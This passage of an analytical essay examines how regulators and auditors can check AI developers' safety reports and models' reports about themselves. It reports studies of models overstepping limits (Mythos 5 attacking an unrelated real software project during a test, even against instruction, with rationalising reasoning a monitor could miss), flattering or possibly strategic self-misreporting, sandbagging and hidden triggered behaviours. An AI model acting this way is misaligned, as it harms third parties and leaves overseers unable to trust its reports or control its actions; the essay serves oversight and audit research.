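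An analysis for the California State Assembly records that legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million during the bill's passage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York also cut its fines tenfold, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Even a $10 million fine would not have deterred a misreport worth $100 million, so the cuts mattered less than their size may suggest. Fines for several violations in one document could add up, but it would take about 100 violations at $1 million each to match the gain.

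The American fines therefore deter little on their own. Let *L* be the company's other losses when a misreport comes to light, such as damages and the loss of customers and staff. To deter misreporting, the chance of detection then has to exceed *b*/(*b* + *F* + *L*). If *L* is $400 million, the required chance falls from 99% to about 20%, and removing the fine would barely change it. In California, a lawsuit by the Attorney General would matter mostly because it could establish publicly that the company had misreported.

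The size of *L* is hard to estimate. Volkswagen's customers learned that their cars were worse than advertised, whereas customers of a company that understated a dangerous capability would learn that its product was more capable than they thought. Some would leave in protest, but others might be content. Liability requires someone to suffer harm and prove its cause, so a company may pay almost nothing for a misreport that ends in a near miss. The state laws leave other legal claims intact, but only the Attorney General can sue for the fines. In Europe, the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as a spokesman stressed in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Losing the European market could cost a company more than any fine.

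The chance of detection depends on what is wrong with the report. A missing document is easy to notice because anyone can check a company's website for an assessment it promised. In September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. A false result inside a published assessment is harder to find because an investigator needs the company's internal records or access to the model.

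California's authorities have begun to demand such records. In late September, the state's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation that includes the Hugging Face break-in (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state's AI safety law did not cover the break-in (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed that law but asked the state to strengthen it after the incident (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). A company that has lost trust may gain from stricter rules, because they make its later assurances easier to believe and bind its competitors too.

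### How good the reports are

Nobody knows what share of system cards contain misreports. Researchers have instead studied what the cards include, and have found many ways a developer can mislead readers without writing a false sentence.

A developer can make its model look better by testing many versions and publishing the best result. McCaslin and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that companies had tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the ten will score about 15 points above their true level on average, even though each test was fair. If the test measures a dangerous capability, the company could publish the lowest of the ten scores and make the model look about 15 points weaker. McCaslin and colleagues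 describe the practice in general benchmarks and warn that similar problems could arise in safety testing.

Changing a test can have a similar effect. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into one with open-ended questions, to make it harder and more realistic. That is a good reason, but a harder test also lowers scores, and a low score on dangerous knowledge helps a company that wants to release its model. Readers can judge such a change only if the company documents it well, for example by publishing results for both versions.

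McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard, STREAM, to expose such choices. Its questions include whether an automated grader agreed with human graders, how the developer recruited the people it compared the model with, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are, so a developer could score well by answering every question about a weak test.

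Outside testing can be less independent than it sounds. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which outside testers chose their own methods, but the developer's experts rated the severity of the model's behavior and wrote the reports. A system card could accurately mention outside testing even though the developer had decided which findings were serious.

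Documentation is also uneven among developers who let anyone download their models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, as short system cards are usually called there, but only 75% had fields specifically about safety. Many of these gave general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how the model was tested. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly the cards covered safety and governance. The researchers counted keywords, which is a crude measure and can't show whether a card is true. Still, the weak link with downloads is a reason to doubt that users reward good documentation, and therefore that reputation alone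 will produce it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview are a useful case because the company declared its own model dangerous. In April 2026, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It called this programme Project Glasswing.

Anthropic said the model was too good at hacking for general release. Holding it back meant giving up sales, which made the claim more believable. But the claim also made Anthropic look far ahead of its competitors, and the organisations that got access were potential customers. A reader could not judge the claim from these incentives alone and needed evidence about the model.

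Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It confirmed a jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

A likely reason for the difference is that exploiting a flaw is easier to prove, because the model has to write a program that breaks into a system, and the program either works or it doesn't. A list of newly found flaws is harder to interpret. To judge how much the model added, a reader would need to know how many of the flaws older models or ordinary tools would have found with the same time and money, and how many false alarms experts had to discard. Anthropic could have helped by publishing such a comparison. "Unclear" does not mean that the claim was false, since Epoch AI had only the public evidence and Anthropic controlled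 who could use the model to produce more.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) provides stronger evidence. It reports that Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and the designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Their withdrawal is stronger evidence than Anthropic's announcement because they had good reason to defend their own design. The case shows that the model could find an important flaw that experts had missed. How much the model helps with the everyday work of finding flaws in software remains unclear, because this flaw was in a mathematical scheme and a company can choose which successes to publish.

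Other claims about the model are even harder to check. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. An outsider would need data from inside the company to test that figure. The company also disclosed that it had allowed 24 hours to test the model's alignment before wide internal use. This disclosure is more credible because it is unflattering, but a day is a short time to find problems in a model that the company considered unusually dangerous.

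On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Readers who had believed the company about the danger now also had to believe it about the safeguards. Anthropic had given up sales by declaring a danger in April, but its sales now depended on the claim that the danger was under control.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

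Employees are often the only people who could notice that a system card leaves something out. A conflict between a company and its safety staff therefore affects how much readers can rely on the company's reports, even if every published sentence is true.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter,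 the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Parts of both accounts could be true. A researcher could break company policy by sharing something with METR and still believe that METR needed it to do its work. A company has legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, including the security of its models. Without knowing what the three shared and what the policy allowed, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified.

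Whoever was right, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with an evaluator may decide to tell that evaluator less. METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers when it assessed GPT-5, and if employees told it less, it would be less likely to learn that an answer was incomplete. Shortly before the dispute, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

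California's whistleblower rules offer limited help in such a dispute. They protect employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the rules do not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients. But if an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

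### Questions to put to a system card

A missing answer to one of these questions is a reason for doubt, especially if it would have been easy to give.

- Which version of the model did the developer test, and were its safeguards on or off?
- What result would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion, and did it write this down before testing?
- How many versions, prompts and setups did it try, and does the card give all the results or only some?
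- How do the time, tools and computing budget in the test compare with what a determined attacker could afford?
- If the developer changed a public test, how did the change affect the score?
- Does a claim of progress include a comparison with older models and ordinary tools on the same budget?
- Which outsiders tested the model, what could they see, and who decided which of their findings appeared?
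- What did the developer redact, why, and has anyone independent read the full version?
- How long did the developer have between the last important result and the release?
- Did anyone inside or outside the company disagree with the conclusion, and could they safely have said so?

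## Judging a model's report on itself

Asking a model about itself takes far less work than testing it. Tests cover only a small part of the situations a model will meet, and long tasks that use tools are hard to set up. If models could reliably predict how they would perform in untested situations, their answers would cover much of what tests miss.

The accuracy of a model's report on itself depends on three things: whether the model can predict its success at a task, whether it can predict its own conduct (such as whether it would break a rule under pressure), and whether its answer reflects the information it has. An inaccurate report is an error if the model predicted badly, and a misreport if it predicted well but stated something else.

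### Predicting success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model estimated the probability that it would solve each task, and separately attempted them all. Every model's average estimate was higher than its actual success rate.

An overconfident model can still give useful estimates if they are higher for the tasks it can solve. One way to measure this is to compare a task the model solved with one it failed and check which had the higher estimate. Guessing would rank the solved task higher half the time, and most of the models did better. Newer and larger models were generally no better than older ones, although the more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to distinguish the two kinds of task better.

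Someone who knows a model's record can correct for its overconfidence. If the model solves only half of the tasks it gives itself an 80% chance of solving, they can treat its 80% as 50%. But this correction requires test results, so the model's estimates can only supplement tests.

In a second experiment, the models could learn from failure. Each model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. Solving an accepted task earned a dollar, and failing it cost a dollar. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its own successes perfectly would accept only the tasks it could solve, earning an average of 50 cents per offer.

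All the models remained overconfident, even after failing repeatedly, but some still made much better decisions. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the jobs, and its profits rose. It had hardly improved at telling which tasks it could solve, but it was turning down more of those it was less sure of. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many jobs as before and roughly broke even.

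This experiment also offers some evidence on whether models state the estimates they act on. Their decisions to accept or decline were close to rational given the probabilities they stated. Those probabilities were too high, but the models did not seem to be acting on more accurate ones.

Working on a task did not reliably improve models' estimates of their own success either. In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chances of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence gradually rose even on tasks they would eventually fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

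Overconfidence makes it harder for a model to sandbag by aiming for a particular low score, because the model would have to know which questions it could answer. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, but the true figure is 50%. To score 40, it would try on 50 questions and deliberately fail the rest, and would end up with about 25. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot by enough for testers to notice.

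The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. The first two experiments were also run with the models' reasoning switched off, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. None of the tasks involved dangerous abilities. For those, the reader of a system card mainly needs to know whether "I can't" is true, and a model's tendency to overrate itself at programming doesn't show whether it is. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which also tested older models, found that the best one slightly outscored people overall, but most did markedly worse than people at judging their own thinking and knowledge.

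### Predicting conduct

Models seem worse at predicting what they would do than what they can do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared what models predicted they would do with what they did in nine evaluations, which tested for behaviours such as demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. The twelve models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted twice because the study ran them with and without reasoning.

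In one evaluation, a model answers exam questions in many subjects, and whenever it answers correctly, a user insists that a different option is right. The model's score for each subject is how often it abandons its correct answer. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict these rates, then calculated the correlation between prediction and behaviour across subjects. A correlation of 1 means that predicted and actual rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the predictions do not indicate where the behaviour is more common. Meta's Llama 3.3 predicted that it would never give in on any subject, so its predictions did not help identify the subjects where it gave in most.

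The table shows the average correlations across all evaluations and models.

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside model's answer, given the same record | 0.28 |
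| Its answer about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour poorly even when they were shown the test items. Their predictions correlated with what they did at 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in behaviour.

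The questions about AI agents in general show that this modest success comes from general knowledge rather than self-knowledge. Nearly everyone in Norway could correctly say that their heating bills are highest in winter, but they would be just as right about their neighbours' bills. To find out whether people know their own bills, a survey would have to check whether they predict them better than a stranger could. The models failed this kind of check. Their answers about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour at least as well (0.28) as their answers about themselves did (0.24), and the small difference could be due to chance. Each model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27).

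Similarity between models may partly explain why they predict their own behavior poorly. On exam accuracy, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model, so each model had almost nothing individual to know about itself. But self-prediction was also poor in the tests of whether an AI agent follows company policy, where the figure was about 97%. Those tests were hard to predict, though, because the model saw only the opening of what became a long interaction.

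The larger models did not do detectably better, but Blandfort and Pawar could compare them with the smaller ones on only four evaluations, so a small improvement remains possible. Where larger models did predict better, their answers about AI agents in general also improved, which suggests that they understood AI assistants better rather than themselves.

### The flattering answer

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they were given the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they were not just giving themselves lower numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing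 the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the analyses they had planned.

The bias could be a sign of misreporting. One evaluation pressures a model to use a forbidden tool. The models almost always denied that they, or any other named model, would use it. When asked about AI agents in general, they gave graded answers that partly tracked the real behaviour. They evidently had relevant information that did not show up in their answers about themselves.

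Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. They gave six smaller models a list and asked how many of the items applied. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item gives an estimate of the answer without anyone having to admit to it. The models' predictions did not improve, which is evidence against the idea that they knew their own rates and were hiding them. But Blandfort and Pawar accept that their experiments can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

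### Training a model to predict itself

Training can make models' answers about themselves more accurate. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models questions that could be checked against their behaviour, such as whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. Leading models sometimes failed on simple cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a maths problem, and both predicted that inserting a particular misleading statement would make no difference. With the statement inserted, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten.

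The study gave a model credit for such predictions only if they were more accurate than the best fixed guess. A model that changes its answer in only 5% of cases, for example, would be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no change", without any insight into particular cases. Zeng and colleagues then trained three smaller models by rewarding correct predictions on a mixture of tasks. All three improved on new material, and training on one kind of question often helped with others.

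The improved answers may not have come from special access to the model's own workings, because a trained Qwen model sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Special access should have given each model an advantage in predicting itself. One other pair of models did show that advantage, so the evidence is mixed. Zeng and colleagues regard the trained reports as advisory and recommend checking them before acting on them.

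Training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. Suppose a model gives in to objections 30% of the time, and its developer trains it to report "30%". If the training makes it give in only 20% of the time, the report is no longer accurate. The developer could measure the new rate and train again, but that might change the behaviour again. Blandfort and Pawar saw this happen when they trained four models on the models' own records. The models learned to predict what they had been trained on, but the gains did not carry over to other kinds of behaviour or question.

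The problem may be smaller for some tasks. Zeng and colleagues mostly used answers collected before training, and updating those answers during training did not significantly change the results. They attribute this to training having changed the models relatively little. A developer who wants to rely on such reports can measure the behaviour again after training to check whether it has changed.

### Revealing hidden behaviour

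The most practical positive result comes from models with a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, so ordinary tests can easily miss it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, worked with versions of Qwen3-14B that had seven such behaviours. One version switched to French when a prompt contained a rare code word. Another had learned to give false answers to trivia questions and then began giving false answers more widely. The models did not normally mention these behaviours when asked about themselves.

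Kutsyk and Zieliński start with the data used to train the behaviour into the model. They record the model's internal activity as it processes this data and as it processes ordinary prompts, and take the average difference as a rough signature of the behaviour. They then train a small add-on that keeps this signature active while the model answers general questions, such as whether there is anything unusual about its replies. A further adjustment stops the model from performing the behaviour, such as answering in French, when it should be describing it.

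The method detected all seven behaviours, though not with every question. Kutsyk and Zieliński asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as successful if at least one answer described the target behaviour. On average, 66% of questions were successful, compared with 39% for an earlier method called Introspection Adapters. These averages include an eighth model with no hidden behaviour, for which the target was a harmless tendency to answer thoroughly.

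The answers also included many false reports. Across the eight models, 29% of all answers confidently described a behaviour other than the target. The earlier method did so in 59% of its answers, and for the behaviours it missed, in nearly all of them. An auditor who didn't already know the truth would have to test each reported behaviour to find out which were real.

The reports seem to draw on the model's internal state. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the method at five stages of training a model to switch to French. At most 8% of questions succeeded while the model had learned little or none of the behaviour, but more than half did once it had learned it. If the add-on had only been repeating the training data, the reports should have appeared from the start.

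The researchers found the relevant state from outside and trained the model to put it into words, so the result is more like a measurement expressed in English than a declaration from a model that knows its own state and can be asked about it. The method also requires the model's weights and training data, which outsiders usually can't get for the leading commercial models.

### Introspection and trained admissions

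The best evidence for special access comes from a more artificial experiment. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, who inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity. The model reported the concept about 20% of the time and never falsely reported one in the control runs. The concept was not in the text the model had read, so an outsider with only that text could not have given the same answer.

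A model could have this ability and still be bad at predicting its own behavior. Lindsey's models reported something present in their activity at that moment. How often a model would lie under pressure is a pattern across many conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single computation contains it. Even for momentary states, the model missed about four in five insertions, so its failure to report a state would be weak evidence that the state was absent.

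Researchers have also trained models to admit faults. Kutsyk and Zieliński describe Split Personality Training, which adds a second "honest persona" to a model. After the model answers normally, this persona reviews the answer and marks it as a pass or a fail. In a test with planted misbehaviour, it detected 96% of cases. That could make it a useful reviewer, but the result does not establish that it draws on the model's internal state, because it may be noticing faults that any careful reader could find in the text. An auditor would also want to know how often it fails a good answer.

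Kutsyk and Zieliński cite work by Betley and colleagues in which some models trained only on examples of a behaviour could then describe it. Wang and colleagues later found that this ability is severely limited when the behaviour appears only after a narrow trigger. Unprompted admissions are therefore least dependable for these triggered behaviours, which tests are also most likely to miss.

### The attack on a software project

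In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it attacked a software project unrelated to the test. The attack did no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

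The model had described the people it was attacking as simulated. To investigate whether better information would have stopped it, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation and edited the summary the model used to keep track of its earlier work. Up to 16 edits indicated that the project's maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

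After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits. After all 16, it gave that answer even more often but continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

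These results show that a model can give the right judgement when asked and then act against it during a long task. They do not show that Mythos 5 was lying, because its answers about harm fitted the information it had and the questions were not about what it would do next. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of the training.

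Part of the gap may have another explanation. Unlike the original attack, which was on real people, the follow-up experiments were simulations, and a model that noticed this during the task could have attacked without believing that anyone would suffer. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised simulations too often. Awareness of testing may also have had the opposite effect on Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked, since its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment.

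The reasoning that models wrote while working was not a dependable safeguard either. It mentioned possible harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. A monitor that accepts such arguments can miss the misconduct, and Anthropic had already concluded from an earlier incident of its own that its monitor probably would have missed it.

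### An unusual kind of declarer

Training shapes both what a model does and what it reports, and can change one without the other. Kutsyk and Zieliński suggest that models default to stock descriptions of themselves as helpful and harmless because training has reinforced that character. If a developer rewards a model for stating that it would never deceive a user, the model may make that statement more often but still deceive users as often as before.

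Fines, the usual deterrent to misreporting, also don't deter a model. Retraining is the closest substitute, but it changes the model instead of giving it a reason to be honest. Whether developers can design rewards that favour honest reports is a separate question.

A model's answer also depends more on the question's wording and the model's settings than a signed statement does. Claude Sonnet 5 answered one of Blandfort and Pawar's questions with reasoning on and refused to answer it with reasoning off. A developer that tried 20 wordings could publish only the most reassuring answer, unedited. Readers would need to see all 20 wordings and their answers, along with the instructions the model received.

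Agreement between answers does little to show that they are accurate. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions were fairly stable across repeated questions, and that different models made similar predictions. Matching answers may all reflect the same general idea of how AI assistants behave. The philosophical case for first-person authority does not solve this problem, because it concerns a speaker's beliefs and attitudes, not how often the speaker will do something.

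### Leads, not clearance

An admission can be much more informative than a denial. As an invented example, suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a serious hidden fault. When asked, five of the faulty models admit it and 95 deny it. Of the 900 sound models, nine wrongly report the fault and 891 deny it. A model that denies the fault then has a 9.6% chance of having it (95 in 986), barely less than the 10% before anyone asked. A model that reports it has a 36% chance (5 in 14). An auditor might therefore follow up an admission even though it is probably false, while learning almost nothing from a denial.

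The evidence supports using self-reports as leads. An auditor can ask a model about unusual behaviour, design specific tests of its answers and discard the answers that fail. Zeng and colleagues found in preliminary trials that self-reports could provide useful ideas for testing a model's safeguards and improving prompts, though the benefits were small and varied with the setting. They also warn that a model's explanation of why it refused a harmful request could help an attacker get around the refusal.

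A model's estimates of its own success can help with everyday decisions, such as which tasks to hand to a person, if someone has compared its earlier estimates with its results. When nobody can test a model's conduct directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking how AI agents in general would behave. Either gives much the same information as asking the model about itself, with less bias in the model's favor.

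None of these studies supports clearing a model for release on the basis of its own denials. A developer still needs to test whether the model does what it says it would not do, and to have it attempt what it says it can't do, with good tools and enough time. A developer that has retrained a model to remove a fault also should not rely on the model's report that the fault is gone, because the retraining may have changed only what the model says about it.

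## Choosing checks and penalties

A system card can contain hundreds of claims, and most aren't important enough to justify the cost of testing them. A claim that a model can't help with a biological attack needs proof far more than a claim that it can read a certain type of file. An authority has to decide which claims to accept as they stand and how to check the rest.

### When a check is worth its cost

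Let *q* be the probability that a report is false, *A* the loss from accepting it if it is false, and *C* the cost of checking it. A check is worthwhile when

*q* × *A* > *C*.

Suppose the claim about the file type has a 1% chance of being false, and a customer who wrongly relied on it would lose $1,000 in wasted work. The expected loss is $10, so a $2,000 check is not worth buying. If a safety claim has the same 1% chance of being false but the loss would be $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, twenty times the price of a $5 million check.

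Nobody knows the true probability that a report is false, but an authority can calculate the probability below which a check is no longer worthwhile. For the safety claim that threshold is 0.05%, so the authority should skip the check only if it can justify being more than 99.95% sure of the report. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety claims need stricter evidence the more severe and irreversible a failure would be. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie proposes no such figure for AI, which lacks the failure statistics to support one.

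The rule can also change the probability that a claim is wrong. If developers learn that an authority never checks minor claims, they have less reason to get them right. Occasional checks on such claims can therefore be worthwhile even if no single check would be justified on its own.

The rule also assumes that checks are perfect. Let *d* be the share of false reports that a check catches, *f* the share of true reports it wrongly rejects, and *R* the cost of refusing a true report. The condition becomes

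*q* × *d* × *A* > *C* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *R*.

If the $5 million check catches only 30% of false reports, its expected benefit falls from $100 million to $30 million. If it also rejects 10% of true reports, and each wrongful refusal costs $200 million, its expected cost is about $25 million and it is only just worthwhile. If a wrongful refusal costs $300 million, the expected cost rises to about $35 million and the check is no longer worthwhile. An authority can avoid much of this cost by responding to a failed check with a second look instead of a refusal.

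Checks can themselves do harm, which should be counted in *C*. Expert assessments burdened truthful applicants, and the attacks on Hugging Face and on an unrelated software project both happened during tests of AI models.

### A signature and an offence

The least burdensome safeguard, especially for an honest developer, is to have a named person sign the report and to make a knowingly false statement an offence. Ireland's gender law also combines a personal declaration with an offence, but the combination may work better for AI because emails and test results can show what a signatory knew when signing, whereas the lifelong intention that Irish applicants declare is hard to disprove.

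An applicant describes their own identity, but an executive relies on other people's test results, which weakens the resemblance. It would help if the person who ran the tests signed to vouch for the results and a senior officer signed to vouch that the report omits no contrary results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that lead auditors might sign too, since a signature requirement improved results in financial auditing.

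People who risk prosecution also have a reason to write vaguely. German law addresses this by specifying the assurances applicants must give the registry, and an AI law could do the same for the most important claims.

### Which claims to audit

An authority should always check the claims on which a release depends. It should also check a random sample of the others, chosen after the developer has committed to the results. Suppose a system card reports 40 results and four are misreports. An auditor who reruns five at random, and can recognise any misreport among them, has a 43% chance of finding at least one, or 70% with ten reruns. If there is only one misreport, five reruns will find it just 12.5% of the time, so random selection alone is not enough for the claims on which the release depends.

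Brundage and colleagues recommend rerunning a sample of a developer's internal tests, which can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. They also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a well-behaved public model and overlooks a riskier one that the company uses internally. The sample should therefore be drawn from tests of all the company's models.

Gender self-declaration is a poor precedent for random audits. A registry has no test to rerun, so an auditor would have to question people about their identity without any reason to doubt them. Tax audits are a closer model, but a tax authority can estimate the overall rate of misreporting from thousands of returns, while AI developers release only a few major models a year.

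Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). An audit often cost less than taking the readings would have, which suggests that auditors never took some of them. When independent teams measured again, they found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit.

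For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Another team repeated 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors.

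Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. A second team can also measure pollution more easily than it can settle a dispute about what a model can do. Still, the experiment is good evidence against letting AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, an auditor may expect to lose the next contract if its report is unwelcome.

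### Records that someone else keeps

Tax authorities get their most accurate returns where employers report the same income. The closest equivalent for AI may be a log of computing use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could record what its chips did, and a verifier would then rerun some of the declared jobs. If the reruns match the log, the verifier can work out whether the chips had enough time left for a large undeclared training run.

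For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier can account for 6.9 million, 300,000 remain unexplained. That rules out a secret run needing a million chip-hours, but not one needing 200,000. Developers can also spread training across several data centres, and more efficient methods keep reducing the computing power that training takes.

A computing log can show that a developer trained an undeclared model, but it is weak evidence of what the model can do. It is also less independent if the developer runs its own data centre. Outside evaluators' records of their own test runs are better evidence of capability, if the evaluators tested the version the developer released.

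A registry has nothing similar, because nobody else keeps a record of a person's gender identity. It has comparable evidence only about surrounding circumstances, such as an applicant's letters to the registry.

### Outside tests where the stakes are high

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and in January 2026 they considered only the lowest level ready for use.

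| Level of assurance | Estimated cost | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
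| Very high | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

If a claim has a 1% chance of being false, a $300,000 audit that catches half of false claims is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds $60 million. But a cheap audit may catch far fewer than half of deliberate misreports, because the lowest level of audit relies largely on the company's word. An authority that suspects concealment should pay for a deeper audit, or skip the audit if a cheap one would only give false comfort.

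Reserving outside tests for dangerous uses is like how Germany separates the register from decisions that rely on it, such as where to place a prisoner. *Selbstbestimmungsgesetz auf der Justizministerkonferenz* (2026), a letter from Bundesverband Trans*, dgti and LSVD⁺, uses this separation to argue against further checks at the registry.

The comparison works well for a model that stays on its developer's servers. For example, an authority could accept most of the system card but require an outside test before the developer loosened the model's biology safeguards. The comparison fails if anyone can download the model, because no later decision about its use can bind everyone who has a copy.

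### Declaring again after a change

Retraining, a new tool or a relaxed filter can make a declaration about a model out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each audit finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and expire when those conditions change materially.

Germany's gender self-declaration law limits repeat declarations and never requires anyone to confirm an entry. Those rules suit a status meant to last, but an AI model can change without any visible sign, so its developer should have to declare again.

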